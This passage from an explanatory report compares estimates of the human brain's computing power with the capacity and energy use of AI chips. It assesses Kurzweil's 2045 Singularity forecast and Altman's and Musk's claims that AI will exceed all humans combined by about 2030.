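The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computation needed for that job to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that each fibre carries a signal about edges or motion in one small patch of the image, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 calculations, ten times a second, to produce the same signal. The retina's job therefore takes 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and multiplied, which gave 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

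Moravec's figure is within a factor of ten of Carlsmith's 10^15, but that agreement depends on how much computation he attributed to the retina and how he scaled it up to the brain. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to changes in the light, among other things. Artificial networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's retina figure. The scaling factor also depends on what is counted, since the brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina but up to a million times as many synapses. With factors from a thousand to a million, Moravec's retina figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and the networks give 10^16 to 10^20.

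Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. A program that recognises objects in photographs about as accurately as people do, on a standard test, needs 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. He supposed that truly human performance would take 100 times as much computation and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the whole brain, though he calls these two inputs "very made-up". They give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and other assumptions give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17.

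His third method, the limit method, estimates a maximum. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules (the Landauer limit), so a brain running on 20 W could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An 8-bit operation that turns two numbers into one erases at least eight bits, so the maximum falls to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Assuming the multiplication circuits used in present-day chips lowers it to about 10^19 FLOP/s. None of these figures is a strict limit on the computation needed to match a brain, because the brain might in principle do something useful that erases few bits but takes many operations to imitate. Carlsmith doubts this because the brain's known parts use far more energy than the minimum. A single spike in the cortex gives off at least ten billion times the energy needed to erase one bit.

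The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and did not check the figures. By one rough estimate, a V100 chip moves data at least ten times as fast as a brain. If the V100's designers and evolution balanced communication and computation equally well, the brain would need no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. But storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, so comparing memory suggests a much larger machine. The research group AI Impacts instead used a benchmark that measures how quickly a computer can follow links in a network. It treated each spike at a synapse as one link followed, applied the ratio of FLOP/s to links followed per second in eight supercomputers, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

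### What 10^15 FLOP/s leaves out

Carlsmith assumes that the right software exists. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how big an assumption this is. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any laptop could run a model of that size, but as of 2020 nobody had built one that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes newer models that reproduce some of the worm's behaviours.

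Carlsmith's figure also covers only the computation needed to run a system, and training one takes far more. He gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train.

Finally, he assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy, which may not be true of a real machine. For simulations of mammal brains, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power.

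### Why copying a brain could take far more

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain, or reproduce its inner workings in a computer. Their figures run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows individual molecules. At a workshop they held, most participants seemed to expect the necessary level of detail to lie between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18, and a model of the cell's chemistry, at 10^25.

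The gap between these numbers and Carlsmith's comes partly from the method of counting. A simulation that updates 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second needs at least 10^18 operations a second, while Carlsmith counts at most one spike per synapse per second. But the gap comes mainly from a difference in goals. Carlsmith's computer only has to turn the same inputs into equally good outputs, by any method, whereas an emulation has to produce its outputs for the same internal reasons as the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would have the memory or would report that it was missing.

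How much detail an emulation needs is still an open question, and the number of brain equivalents depends heavily on the answer. The one-gigawatt data centre that had a million brain equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each would have a thousand at 10^18. At 10^25, it could run one brain at a ten-thousandth of normal speed. Estimates like Carlsmith's are the relevant ones for claims about how much cognitive work machines can do, but forecasts of simulated people need the higher figures.

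### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers use a figure near 10^15 FLOP/s, but they don't all provide new evidence for it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from it and then raises it to about 3 × 10^16 for the hardest tasks, because the brain is so efficient. The model allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, in line with reviews that count events at synapses, and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. Most such estimates multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, so an error in that method would make all of those estimates wrong.

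The main disagreement comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which puts the brain at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s in double precision (64-bit numbers), and at 6.2 × 10^18 by a second calculation. The paper's range comes from multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second, the fastest a neuron can fire because it needs half a millisecond to a millisecond to recover after each spike. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same formula would give about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The paper's range therefore assumes that every neuron fires as fast as it can, and Lennie's calculation shows that no brain has enough energy for that.

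*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) also lists the brain at 10^18 FLOP/s, in a table comparing it with computer chips. So published figures still differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and none of this work shows which is right.

### Watts per brain equivalent

The power needed to match one brain is the computation assumed for a brain divided by a chip's operations per joule. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* lists 0.357 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule for the V100 and 0.78 × 10^12 for its 2020 successor, the A100. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, a brain equivalent needs 2,800 W on the V100, 1,280 W on the A100 and about 700 W on the H100 of 2022. Nvidia rates its B200, announced in 2024, at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 9 × 10^15 at 4-bit precision on 1,000 W, so a brain equivalent needs 440 W at 16-bit precision or 110 W at 4-bit.

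| Computation assumed for one brain | H100, 16-bit | B200, 16-bit | B200, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 7 W | 4.4 W | 1.1 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 700 W | 440 W | 110 W |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 70 kW | 44 kW | 11 kW |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 700 MW | 440 MW | 110 MW |

To perform 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a B200 needs 22 times the brain's 20 W. At 4-bit precision, it needs slightly more than the whole body's 100 W. Chips are already more efficient than brains if 10^13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, but hundreds or thousands of times less efficient if it takes 10^17.

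*More than MACs* (2025) compares the efficiency of brains and chips directly by counting each spike at a synapse as one operation. At an average of 0.7 spikes a second, a 20 W brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion of these operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey it cites fall below that range. The B200 performs 2.25 trillion operations per joule at 16-bit precision, which is also below the range, but 9 trillion at 4-bit precision, which is within it.

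The 4-bit figures overstate the machine's efficiency, though. A 4-bit number has only 16 values, fewer than the 26 or so levels of a synapse, and Carlsmith had 8-bit operations in mind for his simplest model. Programs that run on 4-bit numbers also usually do some calculations at higher precision. At 8-bit precision, the B200 needs about 220 W per brain equivalent.

These are also peak speeds, which a chip reaches only when data arrives fast enough to keep every part of it busy. Large training runs often achieve 30 to 50% of the peak, and a chip generating text for a single user may achieve far less, because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Manufacturers sometimes double the peak they quote by assuming that half of the multiplications involve a zero and can be skipped. This seems to explain why *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* lists a server with eight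 A100s at 5,000 trillion operations a second, which is 16 times its figure for one A100 rather than eight times.

A complete Nvidia server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kW, or about 1,800 W per chip. Counting the whole server raises the 4-bit figure from 110 W to 200 W, excluding the power used to cool the building. It is fairer to compare this higher figure with the body's 100 W, since the body also feeds and cools the brain.

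Memory could matter even more. Storing four bits for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 50 to 500 terabytes. That would fill the memory of roughly 280 to 2,800 B200s, which would draw 280 kW to 2.8 MW. Many copies of the same system could share most of this memory, so the power per copy might still be low, but a brain equivalent running alone could use a great deal of power.

### Twenty years of food

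On 20 February 2026, at an event in New Delhi, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the energy AI uses. Altman thought the concern was fair but objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human", he said, citing about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him as including the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

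The remark drew criticism, mostly for comparing people with machines at all. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. The German technology site heise's *Sam Altman* calls the remark a "strange comparison".

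A human body running at 100 W for 20 years uses about 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). This figure is a little high because children use less energy than adults, but it leaves out the energy used to grow, transport and cook food. The brain accounts for 3.5 MWh of the total.

Few AI companies publish how much computing their training runs use. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train. At 700 W each, the chips used about 21,600 MWh, as much energy as 1,230 people use while growing up. Frontier models have become larger since then, and a run that used ten times as much energy would match the amount used by about 12,300 people.

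Training one model takes far more energy than raising one person, but a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, while every person has to grow up separately. If a million copies of the Llama model worked at once, each copy's share of the training energy would be 21.6 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a person gets from nine days of food. If a copy and a person work for equally long, each copy's share equals the energy used to raise a person when there are 1,230 copies. But a person may work for 40 years, and a company may replace a model after one. In that case, it would take about 49,000 copies for the training energy per year of work to equal that of raising a person.

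If enough copies of a model are run, the energy used to train it hardly matters, and the comparison depends on the energy used to run it. One brain equivalent at 440 W uses 3.9 MWh a year, while a human body uses 0.9 MWh. Altman preferred to compare single answers, and said AI has "probably" already caught up by this measure. In June 2025 he had put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a human brain uses in about a minute and a whole body in 12 seconds. If a question would take a person ten minutes, the machine uses less energy, provided its answer is as good. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the figure predates GPT-5 and that some requests use much more energy than others.

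Even a very efficient answer from a machine adds to the world's energy use, though, because people eat whether or not they are answering questions.

Counting evolution changes the totals much more. If each of the 100 billion people Altman mentioned had used 17.5 MWh, the total would be 1.75 million terawatt-hours, about 54 years of the world's present electricity generation and 80 million times the energy of the Llama run. Divided among the people alive today, that is about 216 MWh each, 12 times what a person uses in growing up. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they also depend on those 100 billion lives, and anyone who includes the energy of human evolution in a person's total has to include it in the model's as well.

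## Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence in 2045

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines and speech-recognition software, started from how much computation a $1,000 computer can do, whereas Bradbury started from the power of a star. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". He called this the Singularity, meaning a change so fast and deep that unaided people could no longer follow it.

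### Where the billion comes from

The calculation in the book uses four figures:

- A brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. Kurzweil had estimates of 10^14 to 10^15, including Moravec's from the retina, and rounded up to be cautious.
- There are 10^10 brains, again rounded up, since about 6.5 billion people were alive in 2005. Humanity therefore performs 10^26 calculations per second.
- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy a computer that also performs 10^26 calculations per second.
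- The world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing.

If $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, the trillion dollars' worth of computers built in one year would perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times humanity's 10^26. By the same method, Kurzweil expected a year's new computers to match humanity in the early 2030s, when $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second.

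The third figure matters most, and the book is inconsistent about it. An appendix fits an equation to the computers of the twentieth century:

**calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)**

This projection reaches 10^26 in about 2049, the date the appendix also gives. The projected value for 2045 is 2.4 × 10^24, so a trillion dollars would buy 24 million times human intelligence rather than a billion times.

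Kurzweil thought such discrepancies hardly mattered. He wrote that if his figure for the brain were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it were a billion times too low, about 21 years later. The date depends much more on the growth rate than on this figure, as do Nachtrieb and Smith's dates for using the Sun's whole output.

The research group AI Impacts went through the argument step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. It points out that Kurzweil compares humanity with one year's production of computers when he should compare it with all the computers in use, though this makes little difference if computers last only a few years. More importantly, he never explains why the upheaval should come when machines reach a billion times human capacity rather than in the early 2030s, when they merely match it.

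### A growth curve that bends upward

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. His points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Speed per dollar took three years to double at the start of the century, two years in the middle and about one year by 2005.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the last part of this curve. The earlier parts cover electromechanical calculators, then machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil argued that each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and that the slowdown gives engineers a reason to develop the next one. He expected flat chips to reach their limits before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular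 circuits to take over.

He also explained the upward bend mathematically. He assumed that computing speed per dollar is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing speed, because engineers use computers to design computers. Both then grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially and speeds up the growth of knowledge, the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

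The mathematics is right, but it assumes that new ideas don't get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Kurzweil also extended his "law of accelerating returns" to technology in general. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting the twenty-first century to bring "more like 20,000 years of progress". *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objects that he seems to have cherry-picked his examples, since many technologies have not followed the law.

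### What $1,000 buys now

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the bits in each, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 3.5 × 10^14 at 4-bit.

In his main text, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025 at the latest, and possibly by 2020. The actual figure was about a hundred times lower at 16-bit precision and about thirty times lower at 4-bit. He did not specify a precision, but ordinary computers in 2005 mostly worked with 32 or 64 bits, so even the 16-bit comparison favors his forecast. At 32-bit precision, the RTX 5090, a $1,999 gaming card that Nvidia released in 2025, performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000. These prices exclude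 running costs, as does Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which tracks the 32-bit figure and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure.

His forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. He expected them to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011, at 64-bit precision.

The growth rate is a more serious problem for the 2045 forecast than the present shortfall. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a range of 36 to 66%, doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was similar over a longer period, with Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 giving about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016. According to Kurzweil's equation, performance per dollar should by now be more than doubling every year. Molecular circuits haven't arrived either. AI chips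 are still made of silicon transistors, though manufacturers now stack memory in layers beside the processor.

The table compares his equation with continued growth of 49% a year. Both columns give operations per second for $1,000, without adjusting for inflation since 2005. Adjusting would change the comparison by less than a factor of two.

| Year | Kurzweil's equation | AI chips at 16-bit precision | Equation ÷ chips |
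|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^13 | 600 |
| 2035 | 2 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^15 | 43,000 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 9.5 million |

On this trend, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy 2.5 × 10^26 operations per second. That is two and a half times Kurzweil's figure for humanity, whereas he forecast a billion times. Using Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and today's population, it would be about 30 times humanity's total. $1,000 would not buy 10^26 operations per second until the 2090s. Twenty years is a long time to extend any trend. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an assessment of Kurzweil's record, likewise says of his forecasts that few trends keep up their pace for that long.

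### More money, and the energy to match

Total AI computing power has grown much faster than performance per dollar because companies have spent more. They spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this unit compares chips by their 8-bit speed. At 16-bit precision, 15 million H100s perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is 1.5 million brain equivalents by Kurzweil's figure for the brain and 15 million by Carlsmith's.

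Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total grew at that rate, it would reach Kurzweil's 10^26 in about 2035, a few years after he expected a year's production to do so. But with performance per dollar growing by 49% a year, spending would have to rise by 68% a year. It would reach about $35 trillion in 2035, roughly 30% of the world's present economic output, and about 50 times present output by 2045. Increased spending has made up for slower progress in chips so far, but it can't do so for another twenty years.

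The computers in Kurzweil's forecast would also need a great deal of energy. A single year's production of them would perform 10^35 operations per second. Even at the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, this would take 2 × 10^19 W, more than 120 times the power of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. If each operation erased just one bit at the Landauer limit, the machines would still use about 14 times as much energy as humanity does now.

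Kurzweil proposed reversible computing as the way to reduce energy use. He reasoned that if a reversible computer made one error in every 10^10 operations, and used energy only to correct errors, its energy use would fall by a factor of 10^10. That would be enough, but no mass-produced chip works this way. The forecast for 2045 therefore depends on a new kind of computer and on prices falling faster than they have at any time in the past decade.

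### The 2024 sequel and two related forecasts

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his two main dates, human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, but his forecast of how much intelligence will expand has changed. In IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), he still expected a "billionfold" expansion of the intelligence of "our human machine civilization". PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* gives the newer figure of a millionfold. This figure describes people who connect their brains to computers, so it is a multiple of one person's intelligence. If everyone did this, the total would be a million times today's human intelligence, a thousandth of the 2005 forecast.

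Kurzweil also lowered his figure for the brain to about 10^14 operations per second, mainly because neurons fire much less often than he had assumed. The lower figure makes the record look better, because $1,000 bought roughly one brain equivalent at 16-bit precision by the end of 2025, compared with about a hundredth of one at his original 10^16. The New Republic's *The Prophet* cites a 20-quadrillion-fold increase in computing power over 80 years. The average doubling time was therefore about a year and a half, which is close to the recent figure for AI chips and longer than the one year Kurzweil had reported in 2005.

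Moravec, who also estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^14 operations per second, predicted in 1997 that cheap computers would match it in the 2020s. He was about right if hardware is measured at 16-bit precision.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, made a far larger claim in *The Artilect War* (2005) and related essays. He imagined "artilects", or artificial intellects, that stored one bit on each atom and switched it 10^15 times a second. A handheld artilect would have about 10^25 atoms and perform 10^40 operations per second, which is 10^24 times his figure for a human brain. He expected a war over whether to build such machines to kill billions of people. His number is at best physically possible, and he did not extrapolate it from prices. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the handheld machine would give off at least 160 times as much power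 as all the sunlight striking the Earth, so its computation would have to be almost perfectly reversible, erasing almost no bits.

### Where the software came from

None of these forecasts accounts for software. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, accused Kurzweil and others of relying on a "deus ex machina" to provide it. Lanier thought that large programs were unwieldy and brittle, and that faster chips did not change this.

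Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to take about a decade longer. He proposed to develop the software by reverse engineering the brain, which meant scanning the brain in increasing detail, working out what each region does, and writing programs that do the same. He said that scanning resolution and the amount of brain data were both doubling about every year, and that researchers already had a working model of parts of the hearing system. He also argued that the brain's basic design couldn't be hopelessly complicated, because the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes.

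In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied that understanding doesn't grow the way computing speed does. They argued that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more special cases they find left to explain, and called this the "complexity brake."

Allen and Greaves have been right about neuroscience so far, since models of the 302-neuron roundworm are still unfinished. But AI researchers made progress without reverse engineering the brain. They trained large neural networks on text and other data, which produced abilities that nobody knew how to program by hand. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better hardware therefore did help researchers produce the software, though not by the route Kurzweil emphasised. He came closer to describing what happened when he wrote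 about a speech recogniser that his company had trained on thousands of hours of recordings, and that anyone could then copy in seconds.

Better methods mattered as well. Thompson (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Chips improved by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so most of the fall came from better algorithms and competition between sellers. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without this method improved by 6 points a year.

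In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only every six years, and he wrote that his forecast did not rely on more efficient software, because hardware would keep accelerating. Hardware then improved more slowly than he had predicted, while software improved faster.

This may be why his date for human-level AI has held up better than the prices he used to support it. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to convince judges in conversation that it is human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The bet requires a harder test, with two-hour interviews.

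## Altman's and Musk's forecasts that AI will exceed all humans combined by about 2030

Since Kurzweil made his forecast, the heads of two AI companies have given much earlier dates for machines to overtake humanity as a whole. Sam Altman of OpenAI gives the end of 2028, and Elon Musk has given dates from 2029 to 2031. Kurzweil published his calculation, but neither Altman nor Musk has published one.

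### Altman's forecast in Delhi

Altman made his forecast on 19 February 2026, in a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to New Kerala's *Sam Altman Hails India's Sovereign AI Leadership at Delhi Summit* (2026), he said OpenAI believed that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. He added that, if OpenAI was right, "more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside inside of data centers" than outside them by the end of 2028.

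The "if" in Altman's forecast is a more important hedge than the "could", because it makes the forecast depend on superintelligence arriving on schedule. Altman used "superintelligence" to mean something that could run a major company better than any executive, or do better research than top scientists, according to Outlook Business. His argument therefore seems to start from what one system can do and get the total from many copies of it. He added that these projections could be wrong but "bear serious consideration". He gave no unit for intellectual capacity and no figure for the share that data centres hold now.

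Altman repeated the date in March at an infrastructure conference in Washington. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes Altman's plan for OpenAI to sell intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity, which gives him a commercial interest in the forecast. In September he told an interviewer that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, but "Now I think it may happen". In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes the remark as an example of a claim that journalists don't question enough.

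### Musk's dates and how they have fared

Musk usually gives two dates, one for AI smarter than any one person and a later one for AI that exceeds all humans combined.

| Statement | Smarter than any one person | More than all humans together | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, post | 2025 | By 2029 | 2025 date missed |
| April 2024, interview | Around the end of 2025 | About April 2029 | 2025 date missed |
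| January 2026, quoted by Fortune | No date | By 2030 | Not yet due |
| January 2026, Davos | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 | First date due this month |
| July 2026, The Economist | No date | About mid-2031 | Not yet due |
| August 2026, post | End of 2027, for anything digital | No date | Not yet due |

Musk's confidence varies more than his dates do. He used the word "probably" in both halves of his March 2024 post (Inquirer, *Elon Musk*, 2024). A month later he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute" in AI would probably exceed all humans in five years. Fortune (2024) reported this as AI becoming smarter than every human on earth, which hides that Musk was talking about total compute.

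Musk was firmest in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as "confident" about the 2030 date. At Davos later that month, he said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year and would "probably" be smarter than humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. In July he told The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" and that "Roughly five years is my guess".

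Only the 2025 deadlines have passed so far. The best evidence that Musk missed them is that at Davos, three weeks later, he still said AI smarter than any human might arrive within the year.

On 31 August 2026 Musk posted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus considers this the old forecast with the date quietly moved back two years, although the two claims differ slightly. The new one leaves out physical work but covers every kind of digital work, and its date falls within the outer limit Musk gave at Davos. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars against each version and got no reply.

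The forecast date for AI exceeding all humans combined keeps moving later. It was five years away in April 2024 and about five years away in both January and July 2026, so it slipped by about 27 months over those 27 months. A few months either way mean little, because "five years" is a round number and Musk calls it a guess. But if the event is always five years away, the forecasts don't show whether it is getting closer.

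Musk also has much to gain if people believe him. His companies develop AI systems and humanoid robots, and he plans to power AI from data centres in space. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says that his decision to look on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests".

### Counting chips against brains

Musk's phrase "sentient compute" suggests counting computing power, which is also the easiest thing to count. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents are a convenient unit. At 16-bit precision, an H100 runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, so each one counts as one brain equivalent.

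According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate holds throughout 2026, the total sold will reach about 52 million by the end of the year.

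Quarterly sales lead to nearly the same estimate. A chart from Voronoi implies that the main suppliers shipped 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the next four quarters would add 33 million, bringing the total to 53 million.

The table starts from the 20 million at the end of 2025, multiplies it by 2.6 for each following year, and divides the result by a human population of 8 billion.

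| Computation assumed for one brain | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Machines match humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 65% | 4.4 times | 30 times | Mid-2027 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.65% | 4.4% | 30% | Spring 2032 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 0.0065% | 0.044% | 0.3% | Early 2037 |

Data centres would hold half of the total by Altman's date, the end of 2028, only if about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s were enough to match a brain, which is near the low end of Carlsmith's range. Musk's latest date requires a less extreme assumption. By the middle of 2031 the chips would match humanity at 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s per brain, half of Carlsmith's middle figure, and measuring them at 8-bit precision would double their speed and close the gap. If Musk meant only computing power, five years is a reasonable extrapolation.

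Musk's forecast doesn't follow from the growth rate he quoted, however. In the April 2024 interview, he said that the AI hardware coming online was growing at least tenfold a year, and possibly tenfold every six to nine months. Epoch AI finds that additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown much more slowly since. Over five years, tenfold annual growth multiplies the total by 100,000, while 2.6-fold growth multiplies it by about 120. At Musk's rate, the total computing power of AI chips would have grown from its level at the end of 2024 to match humanity's by early 2028, using Carlsmith's middle figure.

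The table overstates machine computation in one respect, because it assumes that every chip runs at full speed on useful work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses about 44% of its computing power to run models for users and the rest for training and experiments. Epoch AI also assumes that chips running models reach only 5 to 30% of their peak speed. Counting only the 44%, and assuming those chips run at 15% of peak speed, cuts the total to about a fifteenth of the table's figure. Growth of 2.6-fold a year would make up the difference in a little under three years, which would move the middle date to about 2035.

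### The electricity for two billion chips

If growth continued at this pace, the world's data centres would hold the equivalent of 2.4 billion H100s by the end of 2030.

Published estimates of how much electricity data centres use differ widely. Brookings gives about 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The Energy Institute gives 788 terawatt-hours for 2025, a larger increase than one year's growth can explain. Our World in Data attributes much of the gap to method. The Energy Institute includes cryptocurrency mining and relies on S&P, which estimates consumption from installed capacity and an assumed rate of use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tries to estimate the consumption of the computers, cooling and other equipment more directly.

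AI accounts for less than half of either total. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* estimates that AI used around 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, less than half as much as other data centres. That is about 160 terawatt-hours, or 18 gigawatts on average, roughly a ninth of the power of all living human brains. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a similar figure of over 10 gigawatts for the chips sold by January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the load in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the consumption of New York state.

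Computing power has to grow about 120-fold between 2025 and 2030 to stay on the trend in the table. Nvidia's chips gained about 30% a year in 16-bit operations per joule from the V100 of 2017 to the B200 of 2024. Another five years of such gains would reduce the energy per operation by a factor of 3.7, so AI's electricity use would have to grow about 32-fold, to an average of nearly 600 gigawatts in 2030. That is 16% of the electricity the world generates today.

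In the IEA's base case, Ritchie reports, data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and AI accounts for about half of that. AI's share of the world's electricity would then only triple. With the same gains in efficiency, computing power would grow about elevenfold, and by Carlsmith's middle figure the machines would have about 3% of humanity's computing capacity at the end of 2030 instead of 30%.

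Either the growth in chips must slow or the IEA's base case is far too low. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the power capacity of its computers, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The largest site can grow faster than the industry as a whole, however.

Musk sees the same obstacle. At Davos he called electrical power the limiting factor for AI, and said chip production was growing exponentially while the electricity supply outside China grew by a few percent a year. He thought that by the end of 2026 companies might be making more chips than they could turn on. If he is right, his date for AI exceeding humanity is in doubt unless the power comes from somewhere other than the grid. He proposes putting the computers in orbit.

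### Counting work instead of computation

A count of operations does not measure what the machines produce. AI companies can also measure output in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and compare it with people's output.

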